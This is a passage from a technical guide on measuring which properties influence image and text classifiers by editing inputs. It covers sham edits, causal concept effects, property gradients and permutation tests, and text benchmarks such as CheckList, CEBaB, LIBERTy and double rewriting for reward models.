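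A more relevant check for the clinic is to measure other properties before and after the edit. *PRISM* (2025), which presents an editor for medical images, uses a classifier with a separate output for each attribute. In its examples, only the edited attribute's label changes. Comparing scores instead of labels would be stricter. In the hair example, measuring wrinkles would expose the false effect, but only if someone had thought to measure them. Chen and colleagues avoid the need to list properties in advance by using a vision-language model to list every unintended change it can find. They found this more reliable than having the model give the edit a single score.

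The editing process itself may affect the classifier, and none of these checks would detect that. A diffusion editor redraws the entire picture, which may alter its fine texture even where nothing seems to change. To test for this, the clinic performs a sham edit, running the photographs through the same editor with an instruction that should make no relevant difference, and compares the scores. If a sham edit lowers the happy score by 0.03 on average and adding glasses lowers it by 0.05, the glasses probably account for only about 0.02.

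In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses sham edits to help find the irrelevant features that a network relies on. A feature counts only if changing it moves the network's output significantly more than a sham edit does. If an analyst selects images with unusually high or low scores, almost any large edit will move those scores. A test that replaces backgrounds therefore needs a sham that also replaces the background, with another of the same type. But a sham edit cannot catch side effects specific to one instruction, such as wrinkles that appear only when the instruction mentions grey hair.

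For properties that people can change, the strongest check on the editor is to compare its edits with real pairs of photographs. The clinic could photograph thirty volunteers with and without glasses, then use the editor to add glasses to the photographs without them. If real glasses lower the score by 0.02 and artificial ones lower it by 0.10, something else in the edited pictures is causing the extra drop. A second photograph of each volunteer without glasses would show how much the score varies from one shot to the next. This check cannot validate edits of age, but an editor that fails with glasses is unlikely to be trustworthy for age.

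When there are too many edited pictures to check by hand, Alavi recommends auditing a random sample of those that passed the automatic checks and calculating an upper limit for the share of bad edits. If a person finds no bad edits in 100 pictures, the true share could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If the edit flipped the label in 2% of all pictures, bad edits could then account for every flip.

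Discarding failed edits can also limit which photographs the result applies to. If the editor fails mostly on dark photographs, the result applies only to well-lit ones. The clinic should therefore report how many edits it discarded and whether the discarded photographs differ from the rest.

### Changing activations instead of images

An analyst could avoid the seams and redrawn skin that image editors leave by changing the activations at the network's inner layers instead of the picture. For example, they could find the direction in the activations that corresponds to grey hair, shift the activations along it and see how the output changes. TCAV already estimates the effect of a tiny shift of this kind.

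In their supplement, Penzel and Denzler give several reasons for preferring to edit the input rather than the model's activations. People can look at an edited picture and see whether only the hair changed, which they can't do with altered activations. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated properties, so a shift meant for one may affect others unnoticed. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate activations into interpretable parts, reduce this problem, but each model needs its own, and they may not find the property of interest.

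Penzel and Denzler consider it crucial that editing an image also works for properties the network has not learned. If a network ignores hair colour completely, two pictures that differ only in hair colour can produce identical activations, and then there is no direction for hair colour to find. An analyst who finds none cannot easily tell whether the network ignores the property or the search was poor. Editing the picture avoids this ambiguity because the score stays the same when the network ignores the property.

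Changing activations can help a developer find where in a network a property has its effect, which editing the input cannot do. But changing activations, like TCAV, requires access to the network's inner layers.

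## Measuring how much the output changes

A classifier produces two output scores for a photograph and its edited copy, and dozens for a gradual series of edits. To compare properties or apply a threshold, the clinic has to reduce these scores to a few numbers. The choice of measure can determine whether the clinic finds no effect or a large one in the same scores.

### The causal concept effect

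The simplest measure is the difference between the classifier's score with the property and its score without it. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell women from men in celebrity photographs. They chose one classifier's training pictures so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When a generative model removed the glasses from a test picture, this classifier's score for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For a classifier trained with a milder imbalance of 60% and 40%, the score in a similar example fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

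The causal concept effect is the average of such differences over many images:

effect = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output score for it, and C is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. E_g is the average over the images that a process g generates. Medical researchers use the same quantity, called the average treatment effect, to measure how well a drug works. If a property has more than two values, as hair colour does, the analyst picks one as the baseline and compares the others with it. The definition also works for text, where g rewrites sentences.

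The process g covers both the choice of images and the method of changing them. Glasses may have one effect in passport photographs and another in holiday snapshots, and glasses added by editing may have a different effect from real ones. A report that "the effect of glasses is 0.05" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the photographs and the editing method. The definition also assumes that g can change one property without changing any others. As Goyal and colleagues note, this can fail if two properties exclude each other. For example, adding a beard to a clean-shaven face changes both properties.

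### How well generated images recover a known effect

Goyal and colleagues could calculate the true effect of colour in the coloured-bar images by recolouring each bar. The true effect was zero for the network that had learned to ignore colour, but TCAV gave colour its maximum score. When red and green bars were equally common in both classes, TCAV gave colour a score of zero, so the earlier maximum score was probably due to the correlation between colour and class in the data.

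The researchers then trained a small network on several other mixtures of colours:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Unedited difference | Decoder estimate | Encoder-decoder estimate | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
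| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The unedited difference is the average score for images with red bars minus the average for images with green bars, with nothing recoloured. Its value of 0.21 in the first row comes from the correlation between colour and orientation in the dataset. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20. When colour predicted the class almost perfectly, the network did use colour, but the unedited difference was still nearly twice the true effect.

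The two estimates in the table come from a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder produces an image from such a list and labels for the class and the property. For the decoder estimate, the researchers drew random lists and decoded each one once as red and once as green. For the encoder-decoder estimate, they compressed a real image, decoded it with the opposite colour, and compared the classifier's score for the result with its score for the original.

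The decoder estimates were within 0.05 of the true effect in every row, but the encoder-decoder estimates were far too low whenever the network used colour, possibly because the compressed list retained some of the original colour, so changing the label did not fully change the picture. This is a serious drawback because only the encoder-decoder method can measure the effect for a particular photograph.

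The same pattern appeared in more realistic pictures. Goyal and colleagues pasted one object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that classifiers easily confuse. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, the true effect was 0.69, the decoder estimate was 0.65 and the encoder-decoder estimate was 0.35. The object always had the same size and position, so it was much easier to generate than wrinkles or facial asymmetry. For coloured handwritten digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, while the differences measured on unedited images were roughly twice as large.

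Nobody knows the true effect of hair colour in the celebrity photographs, so the researchers calculated a reference value using pictures from another generative model, StarGAN. Their encoder-decoder estimates came within 0.01 of that value. This agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the researchers calculated the reference with the encoder-decoder procedure too, and two generative models can make the same mistake, such as changing make-up along with hair colour.

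Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for such cases. The first is to estimate the effect of a property that must matter, such as the class itself. Changing one digit into another had an effect of 0.152, compared with 0.2 for a complete switch between two of the ten classes. The second is to use a property that cannot matter. A dummy property that they assigned at random to half of the digits had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, although they may still be wrong if they pass both. A weaker generative model gave less accurate estimates for the digits, so an estimated effect can change even when the classifier stays the same.

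### Signed and absolute property gradients

The causal concept effect compares only two values of a property, so it can miss what happens between them. Penzel and Denzler give the analogy of a drug that helps at a moderate dose but not at a very high one. A trial that gave patients either nothing or the highest dose would show no benefit. They therefore measure how the score changes across a series of edits.

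Suppose an age classifier receives five pictures of the same young person, with hair that changes in equal steps from brown through grey to white. Its scores for "old" are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The difference between the first and last scores is zero, although the prediction changed to "old" and back.

The property gradient is the change in the score per step. The usual way to estimate it from a series is by finite differences. For a picture in the middle of the series, the gradient is half the difference between the next score and the previous one. For the first and last pictures, it is the difference from the only neighbour. The five gradients are:

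- 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3
- (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0
- (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3
- 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

Their average is 0. Büchner and colleagues use this mean signed gradient to measure the influence of facial symmetry. A positive value means that the score tends to rise with the property, and a negative one that it tends to fall. Penzel and Denzler drop the minus signs before averaging, which gives

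(0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.24

They call this the expected property gradient magnitude. It means that the score changed by an average of 0.24 per step, in either direction.

The mean signed gradient gives little information beyond the difference between the first and last scores, because every score except the first two and the last two cancels out when the gradients are summed. In a series of ninety pictures, the scores in between could peak and dip any number of times without changing the result. The signed gradient shows the direction of a steady response, but a value near zero does not rule out a large effect.

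The magnitude detects peaks and dips, but it doesn't show direction and it also counts random fluctuations. If a score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over 100 steps, the magnitude is 0.002. A score that has no trend and fluctuates randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0035 has about the same magnitude. The magnitude can also understate very rapid changes. The scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 have a magnitude of 0.24, the same as the earlier series, because the neighbours of each middle picture have equal scores, which makes its gradient zero. Averaging the absolute differences between consecutive scores would give 0.6 for this series and 0.3 for the earlier one. Because an average can hide such differences, it is worth plotting the scores before relying on one.

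For two pictures, the magnitude is the absolute difference between their scores. Its average over many photographs can differ from the causal concept effect, which keeps the sign of each change, so that increases for some faces cancel out decreases for others.

### Step size and type of score

The magnitude of a gradient depends on the step size. If the score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, the magnitude is 0.15 with four steps and 0.015 with forty, even though the classifier and the range of the property are the same. Extending a series past the point where the hair is completely white also lowers the average, because the added pictures hardly differ. Random fluctuations don't shrink with the step size, so they make up a larger share of the magnitude in a finer series.

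The clinic should compare two gradients only if their steps are comparable. If it can measure the property in each picture, it can divide the change in score by the change in the property to get, for example, the change in score per year of apparent age. Otherwise, it should at least report the number of steps and show the first and last pictures.

The type of score matters just as much. With two classes, the softmax score p depends on the difference d between the two logits:

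p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With two classes, raising the logit difference d from 0 to 1 raises the softmax score p from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising d from 4 to 5 raises p only from 0.982 to 0.993. The logit difference changes by the same amount, but the softmax gradient is about twenty times smaller in the second case. A property can therefore appear unimportant because the classifier was already very confident. Individual logits avoid this problem, but a property that adds the same amount to every logit gives each one a gradient while leaving the softmax scores and the label unchanged. The softmax score is better for judging practical consequences, and the difference between logits is better for detecting an influence that high confidence hides.

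### The permutation test

Penzel and Denzler use a permutation test to distinguish an orderly response from random fluctuation. It works on the series of scores for one photograph:

1. Put the scores in the order of the property's values and calculate the gradient magnitude.
2. Shuffle the scores, so that they no longer follow this order, and calculate the magnitude again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
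4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffles whose magnitude is at least as extreme as the original.
5. Call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.01.

A smooth response has smaller steps than a shuffled one, so the correct tail here is the lower one, even though "extreme" means "large" for many statistics. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 pictures. The original magnitude is about 0.011, and shuffling raises it to about 0.17 by putting high scores next to low ones. Practically every shuffle exceeds the original, so an analyst who counted the larger values would get a p-value of 1 for a perfectly regular response. The upper tail matters if the analyst uses the differences between consecutive scores and the score jumps up and down at every step, because shuffling makes such a series smoother.

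The pseudo-code in the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* doesn't specify the direction of the comparison. It calls a function named "compare", with a comment that the direction depends on the statistic. The accompanying text describes the statistic as two-sided, so a reimplementation should count the shuffles with smaller and larger values separately, take the lower of the two shares and double it. For the signed gradient, Büchner and colleagues instead count the shuffles with a larger absolute value, which is correct because shuffling destroys any overall rise or fall.

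The pseudo-code can also return a p-value of exactly 0, which 10,000 shuffles cannot justify. Adding one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total number of shuffles prevents this. Shuffles that tie with the observed result should count as extreme. Otherwise, a classifier that gives every picture the same score would have no extreme shuffles, and the code would label its response significant.

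Even a correct permutation test measures only how orderly the response is. Making every change in the score a thousand times smaller would leave the p-value the same. Neighbouring pictures in a gradual series are also nearly identical, so most classifiers will give them similar scores, and almost any drift will be statistically significant. That drift may not come from the property being tested. For example, if the editor gradually blurs the skin as it turns the hair grey, the blur also produces an orderly response. A series of sham edits, which leave the property unchanged, would be a more demanding comparison than shuffled scores.

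### Cats, dogs and fur colour

The cats-and-dogs experiment shows how these measures behave when the bias is known. Penzel and Denzler used a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6, to sort the pictures by whether each animal had dark fur. They trained one network on all the pictures, one on only the dark cats and light dogs, and one on only the light cats and dark dogs.

| Training pictures | Number | Accuracy on all test pictures | On dark cats and light dogs | On light cats and dark dogs |
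|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,005 | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 3,881 | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 4,124 | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

They then took a picture of a light dog and gradually darkened either its fur or the background. The gradients are the average change in the softmax score for "cat" per step:

| Training pictures | Fur gradient | Flip? | Background gradient | Flip? |
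|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six responses were significant at the 0.01 level. The smallest, 0.00006 per step, would change the output by about half a percentage point over 90 steps. The project page for *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes background brightness as unimportant. This is reasonable given the small gradients and the absence of flips, but judging by the p-values alone, the background would seem to matter for all three networks.

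The fur gradients are harder to interpret. The network trained on all the pictures never mistook the dog for a cat, yet its gradient is only about 10% lower than those of the two biased networks. Over about 90 steps, its score must have moved by a total of roughly 0.9. Because the score stayed below 0.5 throughout, it must have turned back at least once, and the magnitude counts movement in both directions. For this dog, the flips separate the biased networks from the unbiased one much more clearly than the gradients do.

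*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* repeats the fur-colour edits on all 2,023 test pictures, divided into four groups by species and original colour, and gets a clearer result. The unbiased network's average gradient was between 0.0009 and 0.0015, and the biased networks' gradients were two to four times as large in every group. These averages include failed edits, which can make a classifier look much less sensitive than it is. For ten light dogs whose edits the researchers had checked by eye, the unbiased network's gradient was 0.0060, more than six times the figure for all light dogs.

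The published paper also compares the gradient magnitude with six kinds of heat map as ways to predict whether an edit would change a network's output. For the two biased networks, predictions from the gradient were right 82% to 84% of the time, and those from the heat maps 57% to 68%. For the unbiased network, all the methods scored about 85%. The comparison favours the gradient because it is calculated from the same outputs whose change is being predicted, while the heat maps show that change only indirectly, through differences between the map before the edit and the map after it.

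Penzel and Denzler also applied three observational tests of conditional independence to the unedited test pictures, measuring background brightness at the four corners. By majority vote of the tests, all three networks used fur colour, but only the two biased ones used the background. In the edited picture of the dog, however, the unbiased network responded to the background most strongly. The tests measure an association across many pictures, while the edit measures a response in one picture, and either could be misleading. The tests also disagreed with each other, as CMIknn found an influence in all six cases and conditional HSIC found none.

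### What prediction flips measure

A prediction flip is the easiest result to explain to a doctor, since it means the patient would have received a different label. But whether a score crosses the threshold depends on where it started. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label in a two-class task, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. A classifier can therefore have few flips either because it ignores the property or because it was very confident about the original pictures.

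For a set of photographs, the clinic can report the share of predictions that flip and the average change in score. It should count flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right, because the two can cancel out in the overall accuracy. In a gradual series, it should also check every picture, since the label may flip and then flip back, as in the example with white hair.

### Grey hair during training

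Penzel and Denzler also used gradients and flips to track a property's influence during training. They trained networks of eight designs to sort celebrity photographs into "young" and "old". Grey hair is less common among the people labelled young, so a network can use it as a clue. One version of each design started with weights learned from everyday photographs, and another started with random weights.

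The researchers tested the network once before training and again after each of 100 epochs, using a series of pictures in which a young person's dark hair gradually turned grey. The table gives the average gradient over these 101 tests, the number of tests in which the prediction flipped, and the final accuracy.

| Design | Gradient, pre-trained | Flips | Accuracy | Gradient, random start | Flips | Accuracy |
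|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 0.0145 | 32 | 86.1% | 0.0114 | 49 | 81.5% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0201 | 55 | 85.4% | 0.0038 | 10 | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0115 | 26 | 86.6% | 0.0034 | 3 | 84.1% |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.0138 | 26 | 85.9% | 0.0021 | 1 | 83.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0319 | 86 | 85.8% | 0.0033 | 5 | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0180 | 42 | 86.0% | 0.0024 | 1 | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0178 | 54 | 85.5% | 0.0085 | 55 | 72.5% |
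| SwinT-S | 0.0227 | 67 | 85.7% | 0.00001 | 0 | 50.3% |

The pre-trained version had the larger gradient in all eight pairs, although the last pair is weak evidence because the randomly started SwinT-S never learned the task. Models with larger gradients usually flipped more often, but the randomly started ConvMixer had a smaller gradient than its pre-trained counterpart and still flipped more often.

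Penzel and Denzler suggest that the pre-trained networks are more accurate because they make better use of correlations such as the one between grey hair and age. The table only weakly supports this. The pre-trained ResNet18 had a gradient five times as large as the randomly initialized one, but its accuracy was only one percentage point higher.

The permutation tests are again a poor guide to importance. For four of the randomly initialized architectures, the response to grey hair was significant in all 101 tests, including the one before training, when the network had learned nothing about age. For MobileNetV3-L, the average gradient was more than six times as large in the pre-trained version as in the randomly initialized one, but the response was significant in fewer tests (78 compared with 95).

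The influence of hair colour also fluctuated strongly from one epoch to the next. Even late in training, the edit might flip the pre-trained DenseNet121's prediction after one epoch and hardly affect its output after another. The network classified the original picture correctly after every epoch, so accuracy on that picture would not have revealed these changes. Penzel and Denzler describe the network as locally "forgetting" the property. A clinic's test of one version of a classifier may therefore not apply to the next, even if the vendor only continued the training.

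It is unclear how far this result extends, because all the gradients and flips in the table come from edits of a single face, and the researchers report only one training run for each design and starting point. Small changes in the weights can move a score near the threshold back and forth across it, even if the network's average reliance on grey hair is stable. Testing several hundred faces after each epoch would show whether the average fluctuates too.

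Penzel and Denzler also tested a second young face, with the same instruction and settings, and found almost no effect. With rare exceptions, the networks kept classifying this person as young however grey the hair became. The two people differed in hair length, apparent gender and make-up, among other things. The researchers suspect that the make-up, which is strongly associated with the label "young" in this collection, caused the different result, but they did not test this. They could do so by removing the make-up from the second face and repeating the hair-colour edits.

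## Testing text classifiers by rewriting their inputs

Text classifiers sort documents such as reviews, medical notes or job applications. As with photographs, a tester can alter one property and compare the scores. Unintended changes are easier to spot than in an edited photograph, because anyone can read both versions in full. But a tester can rarely change text gradually, the way they can darken a dog's fur in a photograph, so most tests compare two versions instead of a series.

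### Four ways to change a sentence

The table shows four ways to turn a complaint about a waiter into praise. The original sentence, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and the human-written version come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). The other versions are invented.

| Method | New text | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a word | Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter. | "But" no longer makes sense |
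| Filling a template | The waiter was friendly. | The lobster and the decor are gone |
| Rewriting by a person | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | "But" becomes "and" |
| Rewriting by a language model | The lobster and decor were excellent, and the waiter was friendly. | The text is longer and more formal |

Even the person's careful edit removes the word "but" as well as changing the property being tested. If the classifier has learned that "but" often introduces a complaint, part of the measured effect comes from removing that word. Keeping "but" would create a different problem, because the classifier was probably trained on few sentences like the result.

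### Templates and CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, present CheckList, a method and a program for testing text classifiers using only their inputs and outputs. The tester writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" and lists words for each gap, and the program produces every combination. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences. CheckList has three types of test:

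- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and counts how often the prediction changes.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the score one way, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, and counts how often the score moves the wrong way.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers and two networks, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained for the same task. The table gives the percentage of failures in some of the tests:

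| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Replace people's names | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

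BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy on ordinary test data (92.7% and 94.8%), but BERT failed most sentences of the last type, while RoBERTa failed few. The letter swaps provide a baseline for the name tests. Replacing a personal name changed the prediction of Microsoft's classifier less often than swapping letters did, so there is little reason to think that the classifier treats names as meaningful. Replacing a place name changed the prediction of Google's classifier twice as often as swapping letters did.

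An invariance test doesn't show the direction of the changes. A classifier that consistently scores text higher with "Canada" than with "Cuba" can have the same failure rate as one whose scores change at random when place names are swapped, but only the first is biased against a country. To tell them apart, the tester needs the average change in score for each pair of names.

### Patient characteristics in admission notes

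Some properties, such as a patient's age, should sometimes affect a prediction, so invariance is the wrong standard for them. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) therefore measured how much predictions changed without scoring them as right or wrong. They tested three networks, BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, that predict a patient's diagnoses and risk of dying in hospital from the admission note. The networks have the same basic design and were trained for these tasks on the same notes, but they had previously been trained on different texts.

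For each property value, a program made a copy of all 9,829 test notes. It changed the patient's stated gender and all the pronouns, inserted an age from 18 to 89 or a label for patients over 90, or mentioned one of four ethnicities. The researchers then averaged each network's predictions over the copies with the same value.

All three networks predicted the lowest risk of death for patients described as transgender. CORe's average prediction was 0.229 for them, compared with 0.239 for women and 0.245 for men. The training data had only seven transgender patients, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the lower risk because most of those patients were fairly young. If so, an older transgender patient could receive a risk score that is too low.

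Age had very different effects on the three networks. BioBERT's predicted risk of death barely changed until the patient was over 90, while CORe's followed the training data closely, including many of its peaks and troughs. The networks predicted a higher probability of irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they process ages as unrelated words rather than numbers. PubMedBERT was slightly more accurate than the others, but its predicted diagnoses were the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity.

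Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death. For CORe, the average fell from 0.243 with no mention to between 0.235 and 0.239. This may have little to do with ethnicity, since adding any word to the opening of a note might have a similar effect. Comparing the ethnicities with each other avoids this problem, but they differed by at most 0.004, and van Aken and colleagues give no margins of error.

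The edits can also produce notes that describe impossible patients. Changing the pronouns from male to female does not remove a prostate operation from the medical history, and a note whose age was changed to 18 may still mention forty years of smoking. The averages include these notes.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

A program can replace a pronoun, but changing a review's opinion of the food is harder to automate, so Abraham and colleagues paid crowd workers to make such edits for the CEBaB dataset. The workers started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. In each edit, they were supposed to make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unknown, and keep everything else the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each text for all four aspects, and five rated it from one to five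 stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended value.

Researchers can use these pairs to measure the individual causal concept effect, which is the causal concept effect for a single text. The classifier gives one score per star rating, so the effect is a list of five numbers.

Abraham and colleagues also calculated average effects in stars. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars and the human rating by 1.84. The same change in service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars, but the human rating by only 0.98. The researchers consider the two sets of effects well aligned, although service affected BERT's predictions almost one and a half times as much as it affected human ratings.

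CEBaB is mainly for checking explanation methods, which try to estimate such effects without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues scored each method by the distance between its estimate and the measured effect, using three kinds of distance. If the measured effect is (−0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.3) and a method estimates half of each number, the cosine distance, which ignores size, is 0. The norm difference, which ignores direction, is about 0.25, as is the Euclidean distance, which reflects both size and direction. If the method instead gets every size right but every sign wrong, the cosine distance is 2, the norm difference is 0 and the Euclidean distance is about 1.02.

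The table shows the average errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | Norm difference | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Uses another real review with the desired aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's scores from the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes the aspect from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
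| CONEXP | Subtracts average scores of unedited reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the network to ignore the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Follows a direction in the activations | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among the aspects | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random lists of scores | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Sampling, which the researchers included only as a simple baseline, did best overall, although S-Learner had the lowest Euclidean distance and INLP matched sampling on cosine distance. TCAV did no better than random guessing at finding the direction of an effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because sampling and S-Learner receive the new value of the aspect, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP do not. The researchers also had to adapt TCAV because its usual score describes many inputs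 at once.

The human edits are an imperfect standard too. In 176 cases, two people made the same edit to the same review, and the star ratings often differed, though usually by no more than one star. Some edits changed more than they should have. One pair, meant to differ only in ambiance, consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The rating rose from one star to five, and in CEBaB the whole difference counts as the effect of ambiance. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore have some error on this benchmark.

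### Rewriting by language models

Language models make rewriting far cheaper. Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents per edit. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to make the same kinds of edit as CEBaB's workers. The prompt named the aspect to change and the aspects to keep fixed. The paper compared this with matching, which searches a collection for a similar review that already has the desired value. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, but ChatGPT's estimates were much closer to the effects of the human edits. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review reduced ChatGPT's error from 0.30 to 0.28.

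This result may only show that ChatGPT edits text the way people do. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote the causal models themselves to get effects that do not depend on anybody's edits. They created three datasets: nurses' interviews about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements. Each text begins as a list of values for variables such as gender, education and work experience, drawn from a structural causal model. GPT-4o then turns the list into a text, following a given outline and a description of the writer.

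The researchers make the altered version by setting one property to a new value, recalculating every property that depends on it, and having GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the random noise, outline and description of the writer the same. They set GPT-4o to choose the most likely word at each step, so that chance plays no part in the difference between the two texts.

On these datasets, matching did better than rewriting. The errors below are averages of the three distances, and they are comparable only within a column because the classifiers and texts differ:

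| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Matching by predicted property values | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Matching by a network trained on the class labels | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The last method was the best of all on LIBERTy, but on CEBaB it was no better than choosing a match at random.

Toker and colleagues conclude that rewrites reflect the language model's assumptions instead of the process that produced the data. But the two benchmarks also measure different things. In the causal model for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree. A language model can't determine how much the degree should change, even if the prompt allows such changes. An employer who wants to know whether a classifier treats equally qualified men and women differently needs the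 degree to stay the same. So LIBERTy's result is not a reason to avoid using rewrites for that test.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they had not trained on this data, responded less to race, gender and age than the networks they had trained. They suggest that the companies' safety training is the reason, but did not test this. The interviews about violence were an exception. In these, changing the nurse's race moved GPT-4o's scores by a total of 0.724, more than for any other model and more than the true effect of 0.484.

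### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score a language model's answers to help train it. Like classifiers, these models turn a text into a number. The researchers found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, even when told to change only the property being tested. If a reward model penalises typos, these corrections raise the score, whichever property that is.

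To show the resulting bias, they chose a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also removed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The starting vowel therefore appeared to lower the score by 2.0.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changes the rewritten review back so that it starts with a vowel again, and the tester compares the two rewrites:

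effect = R(rewritten back) − R(rewritten once)

Here R is the score, and the review originally had the property. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0. Like a sham edit of a photograph, the second rewrite ensures that the editor has rewritten both texts.

When the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the error grew for both single rewrites and a simple comparison of unedited reviews, while the double rewrite's error stayed close to zero. They then tested whether a review's length affected a sentiment classifier, which it should not. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple comparison became badly wrong, while estimates from single rewrites drifted only slightly and those from double rewrites remained stable. For several widely used reward models, the simple comparison estimated a much larger effect of length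 than the double rewrite did, so part of these models' apparent preference for long answers may come from the data used to test them.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is correct on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effects simply add to the effect of the property. The first condition can easily fail. Suppose age has no effect on a classifier's score, but correcting typos raises the score by 0.05 and mentioning a walking stick lowers it by 0.03. A language model corrects the typos in every rewrite, adds a walking stick whenever it makes a patient old, and removes it when it makes the patient young again. For a note about a young patient, a single rewrite gives an effect of 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The double rewrite removes the bias from the typos but not from the walking stick, so it gives −0.03, which is further from the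 true value of zero. Someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites to check for such changes.

### Language models as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier, many users now ask a general language model for a label. This adds random variation, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to probabilities that it calculates. Suppose a model labels a case "urgent" 70% of the time, whatever the patient's gender. If a tester asks once about the man and once about the woman, the labels will differ in

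2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of such pairs. The share of urgent labels will be the same for both genders on average, but someone who counts prediction flips will see a large effect that does not exist.

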